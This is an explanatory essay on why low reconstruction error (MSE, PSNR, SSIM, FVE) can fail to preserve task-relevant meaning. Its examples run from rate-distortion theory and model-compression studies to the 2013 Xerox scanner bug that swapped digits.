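# Low reconstruction loss as a misleading measure of preserved meaning

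## What reconstruction loss measures and what it leaves out

Reconstruction loss measures how far a rebuilt signal is from the original, usually averaged over many examples. Engineers use it to train and score systems that compress, transmit or explain data, such as image compressors, radio links, medical scanners and tools that describe the inside of a neural network. A copy with lower loss is closer to the original, but it may not serve its intended purpose.

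In *Is Semantic Communications Secure?*, Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2022) trained a transmitter and a receiver to pass small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, taken from the standard MNIST collection, over a noisy radio channel. They trained a third network to read the digits at the far end. When they added a small, deliberately chosen disturbance to each picture before transmission, the average error between the original and rebuilt pictures rose from 0.019 to 0.09. They consider both values small, and write that the received images "may look similar" to the originals. Yet the third network read only 11% of them correctly, about what it would get by guessing among ten digits. Engineers have since developed defences, but most of these still assume disturbances of a fixed or limited kind, according to the survey *Secure Semantic Communications via AI Defenses* (2026).

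### How a system learns to rebuild its input

The link is an autoencoder. An encoder turns the data into a shorter code, a decoder turns the code back into data, and the two learn together to reproduce the input. MIT's *Representation Learning*, a set of course notes, describes the encoder as a function from *d* numbers to *k* numbers, with *k* smaller than *d*. This bottleneck is essential because if *k* equalled *d*, the system could achieve a perfect loss by copying every number, without learning anything about the data. In the radio experiment, a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers, had to pass through a code of 40 numbers. Much of the detail has to be dropped, and which detail is dropped depends largely on how the designer measures the error.

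Training uses gradient descent. A program computes how the loss would change with each adjustable weight in the two networks, moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Reconstruction suits this procedure well because the input is also the correct answer, so nobody has to label the pictures. The same subtraction also works on pixels, sound samples or the activations of a neural network (the numbers it holds at one layer while processing an input). Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, add that squared error has no parameters to set, takes one multiplication and two additions per sample, and has a gradient that is easy to compute. They also attribute its popularity partly to convention, since researchers have to report it if they want to compare their methods with earlier ones.

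In *The Transmission of Information*, Fano (1949) wrote that Norbert Wiener used mean-square error in his theory of prediction for "mathematical convenience", and warned that the criterion might not be useful in certain practical problems.

### Four common measures

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between original and rebuilt values. For an original *x* and a copy *y* with *N* values each,

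$$\mathrm{MSE}(x,y)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose a strip of four pixels has the values 100, 100, 100 and 120 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The last pixel is a faint mark on a plain background, and the receiver is looking for that mark. One copy makes every pixel 10 steps brighter, so each squared error is 100 and the mean squared error (MSE) is 100. A second copy reproduces the background exactly but also gives the last pixel the background value of 100, which erases the mark. Its only error is 20, which squares to 400, and averaging over four pixels again gives an MSE of 100. Only the first copy still shows the mark, as clearly as the original did.

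| | Brighter copy | Copy without the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 110, 110, 110, 130 | 100, 100, 100, 100 |
| MSE | 100 | 100 |
| PSNR | 28.1 dB | 28.1 dB |
| SSIM (constants set to zero) | 0.996 | 0 |
| FVE | −0.33 | −0.33 |

Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) restates the MSE in decibels, relative to the largest possible pixel value *L*:

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=10\log_{10}\frac{L^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

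A higher PSNR is better, and compressed photographs of decent quality usually have one between 30 and 50 dB. PSNR is convenient for comparing images with different brightness ranges, but Wang and Bovik point out that it otherwise adds no information to the MSE.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches of the two images in brightness, contrast and pattern, and then averages over the patches:

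$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\times\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

In this formula, μ is the average brightness of a patch, σ² is its variance, and σ with both subscripts is the covariance, which is high when the two patches get lighter and darker in the same places. The constants *C* keep the two fractions stable when a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. A perfect match gives 1. In the four-pixel example, SSIM separates the two copies sharply, although the usual constants would raise the 0 to about 0.4 because the mark is so faint.

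Wang and Bovik damaged a photograph of Einstein in six ways, with an MSE between 306 and 313 each time. The SSIM ranged from 0.58, for added noise and for heavy JPEG compression, to 0.99, for a uniform change of brightness. These scores match what a viewer sees much better than the MSE does. But when they shifted the photograph slightly sideways, the MSE rose to about 870 and the SSIM fell to 0.40, although the picture had lost almost nothing that a viewer would care about. Neither a good score nor a poor one therefore reliably shows whether a picture is intact.

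Fraction of variance explained (FVE) puts the error next to that of a crude competitor, one that always answers with the average:

$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\mathrm{MSE\ of\ always\ answering\ with\ the\ average}}$$

A perfect copy has an FVE of 1, a copy with the same error as the average has 0, and a copy with a larger error has a negative FVE. If the four pixels are the whole dataset, their average is 105, and a strip of four 105s has an MSE of 75. Both copies have a negative FVE because their MSE is 100. A uniform grey strip would also have a higher PSNR than their respectable-sounding 28 dB.

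A middling FVE requires little information. Cover and Thomas (1991), in *Rate Distortion Theory*, work through the case of a normally distributed quantity with variance σ². If the sender transmits nothing, the receiver can only guess the average, and the mean squared error is σ². If the sender transmits one bit per number, indicating whether it is above or below the average, the error falls to 0.36σ², which is an FVE of 0.64.

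### The designer chooses the measure

None of these formulas follows from the theory of communication. Claude Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the work that founded the field, observed that exact transmission of a continuous signal would in general need a channel of infinite capacity. Practical systems have to accept some tolerance, and somebody has to define it. Shannon showed that, under broad assumptions, any reasonable criterion of fidelity comes down to an average:

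$$v=\iint P(x,y)\,\rho(x,y)\,dx\,dy$$

*P*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that message *x* is sent and *y* is recovered, and ρ(*x*, *y*) is how undesirable it is to receive *y* when *x* was sent. Shannon listed several choices of ρ without ranking them: squared error, absolute error, squared error with different weights for different frequencies, the share of wrong symbols, and an "intelligibility" criterion for speech, which is the share of words that a listener misinterprets. He had no formula for intelligibility, but he thought that enough experiments could in principle determine one.

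The function ρ, later called a distortion measure, assigns a non-negative penalty to representing one value by another. Given a source, a distortion measure and a tolerated average distortion, the theory gives the minimum number of bits needed. This result is only as relevant as the distortion measure used. Cover and Thomas note that squared error is a poor match for human hearing and sight, since a speech recording and a slightly delayed copy sound alike but have a large squared error between them. In 1991, they still saw no real alternative to squared error for images.

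Text shows why the choice of error measure matters. Fano observed that a telegram with one wrong letter usually remains understandable, while a wrong digit in a number makes the message incorrect. If the message is "meet at gate 7", then "meat at gate 7" and "meet at gate 1" have the same share of wrong characters, one in 14, but only the second sends the traveller to the wrong gate. A designer could weight an error in a digit a hundred times as heavily as an error in a letter. Shannon's framework would allow this just as well, but the designer would have to know beforehand that the digits matter.

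### Low error, low relative error and a preserved outcome

Developers who report a good reconstruction may be making any of three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the error is low, that it is low compared with some baseline, or that the receiver can still perform the task.

The radio experiment is an example. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31 on the usual scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, so a receiver that filled every picture with the same average grey would have an MSE of about 0.095. If the experiment's error values use that scale, the undisturbed link has an FVE of about 0.80, and the attacked link, with an MSE of 0.09, has an FVE of about 0.05. An average computed separately for each pixel position would be a stricter baseline. The attacked link's reconstruction is therefore poor despite its small MSE, which weakens the experiment as a demonstration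 that a *good* copy can lose its meaning.

However, a copy can beat the baseline by a wide margin and still lose important content. If the strip with the missing mark were part of a larger photograph with a pixel variance of 2,500 and the average squared error were again 100, the FVE would be 0.96, but the mark would still be missing. Regions that are easy to reconstruct can also inflate a score. *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026), which reconstructs images from the signals of nerve cells in the retina, reports SSIM over only the object in its flashed images, because correctly reproducing the large black background would otherwise raise the score.

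Reconstruction loss does not directly measure whether the receiver can still perform the downstream task, which is whatever the receiver does with the rebuilt data, such as reading a digit or finding a lesion. The target property is the quantity that matters for that task, and a proxy measure is a quantity that people measure in its place. Pixel error is usually a proxy. It can be a sound one under mathematical conditions on how strongly small changes in the data affect the task.

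Researchers in some fields report both reconstruction error and how well the properties they need are preserved. *CSST-PSFNet* (2026) presents a model that reconstructs the blur a space telescope gives to a point of light. Its evaluation includes pixel error, PSNR and SSIM, as well as the size and ellipticity of the blur. Cosmologists need the size and ellipticity because they infer the distribution of mass from slight distortions in the shapes of distant galaxies, and an error in the modelled shape of the blur could be mistaken for such a distortion. This kind of evaluation takes more thought than a single pixel score, and it is possible only because the astronomers know which properties they will use.

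### Three ways in which meaning is lost

A system can discard information the task needs, replace it with something plausible, or preserve it in a form the receiver misreads, and these problems have different remedies.

In the simplest case, an autoencoder discards something that matters. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Representation Learning*, a chapter of their textbook *Deep Learning*, describe a robot whose autoencoder, trained on MSE, failed to reconstruct a ping pong ball that the robot needed for its task. The same robot coped well with larger objects such as baseballs. They explain that under pixel-wise MSE, an object is important only if it changes the brightness of many pixels. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a ball covers 20 pixels in an image of 10,000, and leaving it out causes the largest possible error at each of them. If everything else is perfect,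 the MSE on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.002, about a tenth of the error on the undisturbed digits in the radio experiment. An autoencoder with limited capacity therefore reduces its loss more by reconstructing the table and the wall more accurately than by including the ball.

Replacement is harder to notice, because the output looks complete. *Inference-Time Search Using Side Information for Diffusion-Based Image Reconstruction* (2025) compares reconstructions of faces from its own method with those from an existing one, BlindDPS. In the examples shown, its own results preserve the person's identity better, but BlindDPS gets slightly better scores on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS (a distance computed from the features of a trained network). The paper calls all three "only proxies" for the quality of a reconstruction. These are selected examples, and part of the advantage is built in, because the method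 can search for outputs that score highly on an identity model. Still, they show that a reconstructed face can be sharp, natural and close to the original in its pixels but look like a different person, which a viewer who has never met the original person would have no way to notice.

In the remaining case, the information is still in the copy and another reader could find it. Sagduyu and colleagues describe their attacked digits this way, as similar in appearance but unreliable for the classifier. But their accuracy figure of 0.11 comes from the classifier they trained together with the link, so we can't tell from it alone whether the digits were misread or destroyed. To tell which happened, somebody would have to show the received pictures to people or to an independent evaluator, a classifier trained separately from the system it scores. That test would not expose a replaced digit or face,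 because every competent reader of the copy would agree on the same wrong answer. Only a comparison with the original would reveal the replacement.

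## When a low error protects the task and when it does not

A low reconstruction error protects a task when the task depends on the same parts of the data that dominate the error, or when the error is too small to change the task's outcome. A signal of two numbers is enough to illustrate both cases.

### A signal with a large part and a small part

Suppose each signal consists of two independent, normally distributed numbers, *a* and *b*, both with mean zero. The variance of *a* is 100 and the variance of *b* is 1. The receiver only needs to know whether *b* is positive or negative. The encoder can send only one number, a weighted sum of *a* and *b*, and the decoder estimates both from it.

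Write the number sent as *z* = *a* cos φ + *b* sin φ, where the angle φ sets the mix. With the best linear decoder, the expected squared error, added up over both parts, is

$$E=\frac{100}{100\cos^2\varphi+\sin^2\varphi}$$

The denominator is the variance of *z*, so the error is smallest when the number sent varies as much as possible. That happens at φ = 0, when the encoder sends only *a*. The remaining error is 1, the variance of the missing *b*, out of a total variance of 101.

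| Number sent | Squared error | FVE | Signs of *b* read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The large part | 1 | 99.0% | 50% |
| An equal mix | 1.98 | 98.0% | 53% |
| The small part | 100 | 1.0% | 100% |

A developer who ranked these three codes by FVE would get exactly the wrong order for this receiver. More training would not help, because sending *a* alone is the correct solution to the problem the developer posed. Balestriero and LeCun (2024) note in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception* that a linear autoencoder trained on squared error performs principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

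### How an optimal code divides its bits

The restriction to one number is not what causes the problem. Information theory gives the best possible code for a given number of bits, and for Gaussian data this code follows a rule called reverse water-filling. *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (2026) states it as

$$R_k=\max\left(0,\ \tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\theta}\right)$$

Here *R* is the number of bits for part *k*, σ² is its variance, and θ is a common "water level", set so that the bits add up to the budget. Each part with a variance above θ has an error of θ. The other parts get no bits, so their error is their whole variance.

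The rule follows because each bit assigned to a Gaussian value cuts its squared error to a quarter. The first bit reduces the total error by 75 if it goes to *a*, but only by 0.75 if it goes to *b*. After three bits, the error in *a* is 1.56, still more than *b*'s variance of 1. The optimal code therefore assigns no bits to *b* until the error in *a* has fallen to 1, which takes ½ log₂ 100 = 3.32 bits per pair of numbers. It divides any further bits equally between the two parts.

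| Code | Error in *a* | Error in *b* | FVE | Signs of *b* read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit, lowest MSE | 25 | 1 | 74.3% | 50% |
| 3.32 bits, lowest MSE | 1 | 1 | 98.0% | 50% |
| 4.32 bits, lowest MSE | 0.5 | 0.5 | 99.0% | 75% |
| 6.32 bits, lowest MSE | 0.125 | 0.125 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 1 bit, the sign of *b* | 100 | 0.36 | 0.6% | 100% |

The accuracies come from the standard model of an optimal Gaussian code, in which the copy is a shrunken version of the original plus independent noise. *Rate-Distortion Theory of Gaussian Mixtures via Posterior Label Sampling* (2026) gives this model. The 4.32-bit code and the code that sent *a* alone both have an FVE of 99.0%, but the receiver reads 75% of the signs correctly with the first and 50% with the second. Two codes with the same FVE on the same data can therefore differ in task accuracy.

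A designer who knows the task can keep the water-filling rule but apply it to different variances. *Task-Oriented Quantization for Quadratic Scheduling* (2026) considers a receiver that needs a linear function *Ax* of the signal, with loss measured by squared error. Water-filling then uses the variances of *Ax*, which are the eigenvalues of *A*Σ*A*ᵀ, where Σ is the signal's covariance matrix. If *A* picks out *b*, all the bits go to *b*. For a receiver that has to tell two classes apart, *Operational Indirect Rate-Distortion Functions for Classification Tasks* (2026) compares ordinary reverse water-filling with a code whose noise levels minimise the classification error. *Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization* (2026) also uses the ordinary rule as a baseline, comparing it with codes based on the information bottleneck, a method that keeps only what predicts the task.

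Engineers still use the ordinary rule in new systems. *SPECTRA* (2026) applies it to the key-value cache, the numbers a language model stores about the text it has already processed. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at an average of one bit per coordinate, the rule drops about a quarter of the 1,024 coordinates based on their variance, regardless of how much they contribute to the model's answers.

### Photographs and handwriting

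The two-part signal is an extreme case, since the receiver can learn nothing about *b* from *a*. Balestriero and LeCun looked for the same pattern in TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. They used PCA to split the pixel data into directions of high and low variance, then trained and tested a classifier on pictures reduced to some of these directions. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with the high-variance directions that explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with low-variance directions that explain only 20%. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the high-variance directions do carry information about the category, but less than their share of the variance would suggest.

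Balestriero and LeCun also show that reconstruction and a linear task have the same optimal code of *K* numbers exactly when the *K* leading directions of the data coincide with the *K* leading directions of the labels. None of the datasets they examined fully met this condition. The directions matched well for pictures without a background, even with a code a fifth the size of the input, but less well with more categories and more realistic images. In a separate comparison on ten ImageNet categories, models with the same reconstruction error ranged in accuracy from 50% to almost 90%.

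Handwriting gives the opposite result. Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026), in *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, repeated the projection experiment on six collections of handwritten lines in five languages. A recognition model trained on the high-variance directions did almost as well as one trained on the full images once those directions covered a modest share of the variance, while a model trained on the low-variance directions failed however many of them it received. This is because a line of handwriting is ink on a fairly plain background, so the pixels vary most where the strokes are, and recognizing the text depends on the strokes.

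The same difference appeared when they pretrained larger models on real handwriting. The two methods that reconstruct missing pixels had average character error rates of 5.5% and 8.7%, compared with 10.6% to 19.2% for four methods with other training goals. Pixel error is thus a reasonable training target for reading handwriting but a poor one for recognising objects in photographs. The projection test also takes little compute, so researchers can run it before training an autoencoder.

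### When an error is too small to change a decision

If the error is small enough, it does not matter how the data vary. Suppose the receiver computes a score *f*(*x*) and decides by its sign, for example "this is a 7" if the score is positive and "this is not a 7" if it is negative. Suppose also that the score cannot change faster than some rate *L*, so that for any two inputs

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le L\,\lVert x-y\rVert$$

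The double bars mean length, the square root of the sum of squared differences. Mathematicians call *L* a Lipschitz constant. If the copy is *x* + *e*, where *e* is the reconstruction error, the score moves by at most *L*‖*e*‖. To change the sign, it has to move by at least |*f*(*x*)|. The decision therefore cannot flip as long as

$$\lVert e\rVert<\frac{|f(x)|}{L}$$

The right-hand side is a safe distance around the input. Multiplying the score by ten changes nothing, because |*f*| and *L* both grow tenfold.

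For the two-part signal, the score is *b* and *L* is 1. An input with *b* = 0.5 keeps its sign under any error shorter than 0.5. The code that sends only *a* returns zero for *b*, so its error has length |*b*|, equal to the safe distance, and its copy lies on the boundary between the two answers. No larger bound holds without further assumptions, because a slightly longer error in the same direction would flip the sign.

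Developers rarely know the error for each input, but they do know its average. To turn the guarantee into a statement about averages, choose any distance *t*. A flip requires either that the input lies close to the boundary, with |*f*(*x*)| no larger than *Lt*, or that the error is longer than *t*. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can greatly exceed its average, and applying it to the squared length of the error gives

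$$P(\text{flip})\le P\big(|f(x)|\le Lt\big)+\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert e\rVert^2}{t^2}$$

The first term is the share of inputs near the boundary. It depends on the task and the data, and reconstruction scores don't measure it. The second term is an upper limit on the share of inputs with an error longer than *t*, and it falls as the reconstruction improves. A larger *t* reduces the second term but increases the first by counting more inputs as near the boundary, so an intermediate *t* gives the tightest bound.

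The bound can require an extremely accurate copy. In the two-part example, guaranteeing at most 10% wrong signs takes a total squared error below about 0.00023, or an FVE of 99.9998%, even with the best choice of *t* (about 0.084). The bound is also quite pessimistic, because the MSE-optimal code with this error would get only about 0.3% of the signs wrong.

### Why the bound weakens with more pixels

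For a signal with *N* values, the squared length of the error is *N* times the MSE. So if the MSE stays the same, the second term of the bound grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

The digit pictures from the radio experiment have 784 pixels, and the undisturbed link had an MSE of 0.019. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the error has an average squared length of 14.9 and a typical length of about 3.9. An error of that length could turn 14 black pixels white, which may be enough to add or remove a stroke. Reducing the second term to 10% requires a *t* of about 12.2. Two randomly chosen digit pictures are typically no further apart than that, so almost every picture has one with a different answer within this distance. The first term is then close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, even though a person might read every copy easily.

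The bound is so pessimistic because it assumes the whole error points in the direction that changes the score fastest. Random noise spreads over all directions. With 784 pixels, only about 1/28 of the noise's length typically falls in any one direction, so noise with an MSE of 0.019 would move the score by about 0.14*L*, compared with the bound's 3.9*L*. An attacker can choose the harmful direction, which makes the bound realistic. A compressor's errors fall somewhere in between. They aren't aimed at the task, but they aren't random either, because the compressor drops whatever adds least to the reconstruction error.

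### Recovering a hidden factor

A related result that involves no decision comes from *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), which studies how to remove a sensitive attribute, such as gender, from a language model's internal representation of a text while keeping everything else. The paper treats the representation *X* as a function of the attribute *C* and a hidden factor *U*, which stands for everything else. An encoder produces a code without the attribute, and a decoder reconstructs *X* from that code and the true value of *C*.

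They point out that a small MSE in *X* need not mean that *U* has survived, because two very different values of *U* may produce nearly identical representations. They therefore assume that someone who knows *C* could recover *U* from *X* in a stable way, so that a small change in *X* changes the recovered *U* by at most *L* times as much. If the expected squared error in *X* is at most ε, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert U-\hat U\rVert^2\le L^2\varepsilon$$

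where *Û* is the value recovered from the reconstruction. This is a real guarantee, but a reader has to compare it with how much *U* varies in the first place. In the two-part signal, with *b* as the hidden factor, *L* is 1. The code that sends only *a* has an error of 1, so the result limits the squared error in *b* to 1. A receiver who always guessed zero would do just as well.

The guarantee is more useful when *U* can take only a few well-separated values. If the closest two are Δ apart, picking the value nearest to the recovered one gives a wrong answer only if the recovery error is at least Δ/2. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a wrong answer is then at most 4*L*²ε/Δ². This is the averaged flip bound without its first term, because no inputs lie near the boundary. Suppose the possible values are −1 and 1 and ε is 0.01. If *L* is 1, at most 1% of the recovered values are wrong.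 If the factor affects the data only slightly, so that *L* is 10, the bound is 100%.

Simai and colleagues also ran a simulation in which *L* is known to be 1, because three of the 16 numbers in the signal are the hidden factor itself. For the representations of real language models, it is still an assumption that the inverse is stable, and a low reconstruction error cannot confirm it.

### Errors in harmless directions

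None of these bounds implies that a large error does damage. *FedPix* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trains an encoder to make pictures hard to recognise. Users' devices shrink their pictures and send the small versions to a server, which needs to classify them but should not be able to recover the originals. On MNIST, the server classified 99.18% of the digits correctly, although the enlarged pictures had a PSNR of only 6.74 dB, or an MSE of about 0.21. This is more than twice the MSE of a plain grey picture. The attacked radio link had a lower MSE, 0.09, but its classifier got only 11% right. However, the FedPix server trains its classifier on the altered pictures, so another classifier, or a person, might not be able to read them.

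To explain how this is possible, Zhao and colleagues prove a bound on how much the classifier's loss can change:

$$|\Delta\,\text{loss}|\le\sqrt2\left(\lVert Je\rVert+\frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert e\rVert^2\right)$$

The matrix *J* describes how strongly each class score responds to each pixel, and κ limits how quickly those responses change from one picture to another. The first term is small when the error lies in directions to which the classifier does not respond, however long the error is. The second term still grows with the error's squared length, which is about 165 for an MSE of 0.21 over 784 pixels. So unless the classifier is almost linear, the bound is too loose to account for the 99.18%.

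They also analyse a simplified model in which all *d* directions of the data have the same variance and only a few of them matter for the task. A linear code that keeps *r* directions, including all the relevant ones, leaves a fraction 1 − *r*/*d* of the variance unexplained, which is 80% when it keeps 20 of 100 directions. A code that kept 20 irrelevant directions would have practically the same error but contain none of the information the task needs.

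For small errors, a single formula describes how direction matters. David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026), in *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, apply it to compressed adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a language model whose other weights stay fixed. If compression changes the adapter's weights by *e*, the loss on the task changes by approximately

$$g^\top e+\tfrac12\,e^\top H e$$

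The vector *g* is the slope of the loss, which is close to zero if training has reached an optimum for this task. The matrix *H* is the curvature of the loss, which describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. When *g* is close to zero, the damage is roughly ½*e*ᵀ*He*, while the ordinary squared error is *e*ᵀ*e*. These two measures rank all errors the same way only if the curvature is equal in every direction the compressor might disturb. Otherwise, two errors of the same length can do different amounts of damage.

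If a receiver of the two-part signal wants only *b*, with a small squared error, *H* is zero for *a* and positive for *b*. An error of 1 in *b* then increases the receiver's loss, while an error of 10 in *a* does not, even though its square is a hundred times larger. If the designer cares about both parts and weights squared errors in *b* by a factor *w*, reverse water-filling gives *b* the first bits only if *w* exceeds 100, the ratio of *a*'s variance to *b*'s.

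David and colleagues also fine-tuned the model Mistral-7B on mathematical problems, compressed the adapter in several ways, and measured how much of the model's improvement on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, remained.

| Compression method | Bits per value | Relative weight error | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive, may drop whole rows | 0.98 | 0.54 | 3% |
| Adaptive, must keep all rows | 1.03 | 0.56 | 86% |
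| Uniform | 1.02 | 0.56 | 86% |
| Two levels, one of them zero | 0.63 | 0.88 | 61% |

The adaptive method with the lowest error had removed rows of weights that contributed little to the squared error but a great deal to the model's answers. Reverse water-filling removes *b* in the same way. When the method had to keep every row, its error rose slightly and it regained nearly all of the improvement.

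The quadratic formula explains why such a reversal can happen, but a second-order prediction got both the size and the sign of the damage wrong below one bit per value. The formula describes small errors, and these were more than half the size of the weights. David and colleagues also did not estimate *H*. One experiment does support the broader point about direction. At the same bit budget, reducing precision in the last third of the network did the most harm, although the adapter's weights were about equally large throughout.

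### Errors of equal size and different composition

If direction matters, a developer could try to report the kind of error a system makes as well as its size. Hasegawa (2026), in *How Vector, Matrix, and Tensor Representations Shape Reconstruction Error*, tested this on simulated recordings from four microphones. Each half-second recording is a block of numbers arranged by microphone, frequency and time. Hasegawa split the squared error of each compressed copy into components, according to whether compression broke the links between microphones, frequencies or moments in time, or removed whole patterns.

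Two of the compressions had nearly the same relative squared error when one source was active, 0.120 and 0.131. The first kept a single pattern across the microphones and raised the error in locating the sound by 42.6 degrees. The second kept four patterns over time and lowered the location error by 0.6 degrees. But the second also reduced accuracy in recognising the type of sound by 4.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the first.

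Sound reaches the microphones at slightly different times, which produces phase differences that depend on frequency. A single pattern across the microphones forces the same phase difference on every frequency, so the direction is lost. With one source, compression over time mostly weakens the signals that the system compares, without altering their phase.

Hasegawa then fitted two simple models to the location damage caused by 49 compression settings, one using the components and the other only the total error, and tested each on settings left out of its fit. The components explained 87% of the variation in damage for one sound source and 86% for two, while the total error explained 9% and 13%. Hasegawa had registered this test before opening the evaluation recordings, which makes the result more convincing. For recognising the type of sound, the total error did almost as well as the components,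 at 92% against 95%.

On three other datasets (artificial signals, recordings of brain activity, and an aerial image with 200 colour bands), the components predicted damage no better than the total error did, and the total error was also unreliable. On the artificial signals, three compressions with a relative error of about 0.3 lowered accuracy on one task by 2.6, 4.3 and 45.1 points. On the aerial image, a copy with a relative error of 0.090 gave 84.6% accuracy, slightly higher than the uncompressed image, while a copy with an error of 0.029 gave 58.2%.

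Hasegawa suggests several after-the-fact reasons why the components failed. The brain-signal classifier was sensitive to every component, so knowing the mix of components added little. Some compressions of the artificial signals removed whole sources, regardless of how the decomposition labeled the loss. For the aerial image, Hasegawa retrained the classifier on each compressed copy, and some compressions probably helped it by smoothing away noise.

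## Scanners that changed digits on clean-looking pages

In 2013, computer scientist David Kriesel's *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents* reported that a Xerox WorkCentre, an office machine that scans, prints and copies, had changed the room sizes on a building plan. The wrong numbers were as neat and legible as the right ones. On the scan, one room was labelled as about 22 square metres, and a much larger room next to it as 14. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* reported that one figure had changed from 21.11 to 14.13.

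The machine had put pictures of the wrong numbers on the page. Optical character recognition (OCR), which converts pictures of text into text, was not the cause, because Kriesel had switched it off. The WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors every time, while a WorkCentre 7556 made different errors on each of three runs.

He found the same fault in a scan of a cost table from several weeks earlier, where a 65 had become an 85. He then printed a page of numbers in 7-point Arial and scanned it. Many of the 6s came out as 8s, with correct 6s all around them. The false 8s had the notch on the left side that an 8 has and a 6 lacks, so they weren't just 6s with stray pixels.

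### From a warning in the manual to a confirmed bug

Kriesel reported the fault to Xerox on 25 July 2013. The support staff reproduced it but had not known it could happen, and he published his findings about a week later. On 6 August, a reader found a notice about character substitution in the settings of his own machine, and Xerox managers confirmed to Kriesel by phone that the company knew of the possibility. Kriesel also learned in that call that the machines offered three quality levels. The level that could replace characters was named "normal" and produced the smallest files.

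Xerox at first defended this as a documented trade-off. On 7 August, vice president Rick Dastin assured customers in *Update on Scanning Issue* that they would "not see a character substitution issue" with the factory default settings. Replying to a comment the next day, he said the small files were useful for storing many low-quality images or sending them over slow connections. He expected customers to choose a better setting for important numbers.

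This defence depended on the better settings being safe. Xerox (2013) gives the defaults in a question-and-answer sheet as the middle quality level, "higher", and a resolution of at least 200 dots per inch. On 9 August, Kriesel reported in *Xerox investigating latest mangling test findings* that numbers were altered at "higher" quality and 300 dots per inch. Another user had already reported errors at the highest quality level, and Xerox had replied that it was confident these were not character substitutions. On 11 August, Dastin conceded that a software bug could also cause substitutions at the default and highest levels, although less often. According to Kriesel, the bug was eight years old.

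The company continued to attribute the problem to "stress documents", which had small or hard-to-read type, had stray marks or had been scanned repeatedly. Kriesel objected that the machines also replaced small but perfectly readable characters.

Kriesel tested the patch on 19 August and found that it completely removed pattern matching, the technique that caused the errors. Xerox released the first patches three days later. Reseller figures suggested that hundreds of thousands of machines needed one, but Xerox had no central list of its customers, so Kriesel could not tell how many received it. The patch could not repair documents that people had already scanned. According to Kriesel, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security banned JBIG2, the image format in which the machines stored these scans, for archival use in March 2015.

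### How a 6 becomes an 8

JBIG2 is a format for black-and-white images. It suits scanned text because the same characters appear many times on a page, and a file can be much smaller if it stores each shape only once. The compression works in four steps:

1. The software cuts the page into small patches, often with one character in each.
2. It compares the patches and groups those that look similar.
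3. It stores one representative patch for each group.
4. For every position on the page, it records which representative belongs there.

A program that opens the file draws the representative at each recorded position. If a 6 is in a group represented by an 8, the reader sees a copy of that 8, so the wrong digit looks as sharp as any other 8 on the page.

Engineers call this lossy method pattern matching and substitution. A lossless alternative, soft pattern matching, groups patches the same way but also stores an image of the difference between each patch and its representative. The decoder uses this image to restore the original patch, so a wrong grouping makes the file larger but doesn't change the digit. Kriesel infers that Xerox's software left out this correction, based on the scans and how JBIG2 compression usually works, because he could not inspect the source code. He does not blame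 the format, since JBIG2 allows both methods.

The grouping depends on a tolerance. Kriesel, in *First assumptions on the xerox scan error cause*, explains that the software reuses a patch as long as the resulting error is not "too high". The following made-up example shows why it is difficult to choose that limit. It has two scans of the same printed 6 and one scan of an 8, each five pixels wide and seven high:

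```
6, first scan     6, second scan    8

. # # # .         . # # . .         . # # # .
# . . . #         # . . . #         # . . . #
# . . . .         # . . . .         # . . . #
# # # # .         # # # # .         . # # # .
# . . . #         # . . . #         # . . . #
# . . . #         # # . . #         # . . . #
. # # # .         . # # # #         . # # # .
```

The two 6s differ in three of the 35 pixels because of specks and ragged edges, while the first 6 and the 8 differ in only two. A tolerance of three pixels, the minimum needed to match the two 6s, therefore also matches the first 6 with the 8. With a tolerance of one pixel, the software would keep the 6 and the 8 apart, but it would also store the two 6s separately and lose much of the compression. Digits in real scans have more pixels and are about 14 pixels tall in 7-point Arial at 200 dots per inch. But counting the pixels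 that differ still ignores where they are, and the few pixels that close the upper loop are what distinguish an 8 from a 6.

The change would barely affect an error score for the whole page. For black-and-white pixels, the MSE is the share of pixels that differ, and an A4 page at 200 dots per inch has about 3.9 million of them. If a hundred digits were wrong by ten pixels each, the MSE would be 0.00026 and the PSNR about 36 dB. If ink covers 5% of the page, the FVE would be 99.5%.

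Xerox's engineers designed this system by hand, without a neural network or any training. It used a similarity rule that was too loose for a method with no correction step.

### Why a sharp error is hard to notice

A reader who sees a blurred digit knows that it may be unreliable and can check the original. A wrong but clean 85 looks plausible, so the reader has no reason to check it, and the scan no longer contains the information needed to correct it. Kriesel argues that such scans have no legal value, even if nobody has found an error in them, because no one can prove what the paper originally showed.

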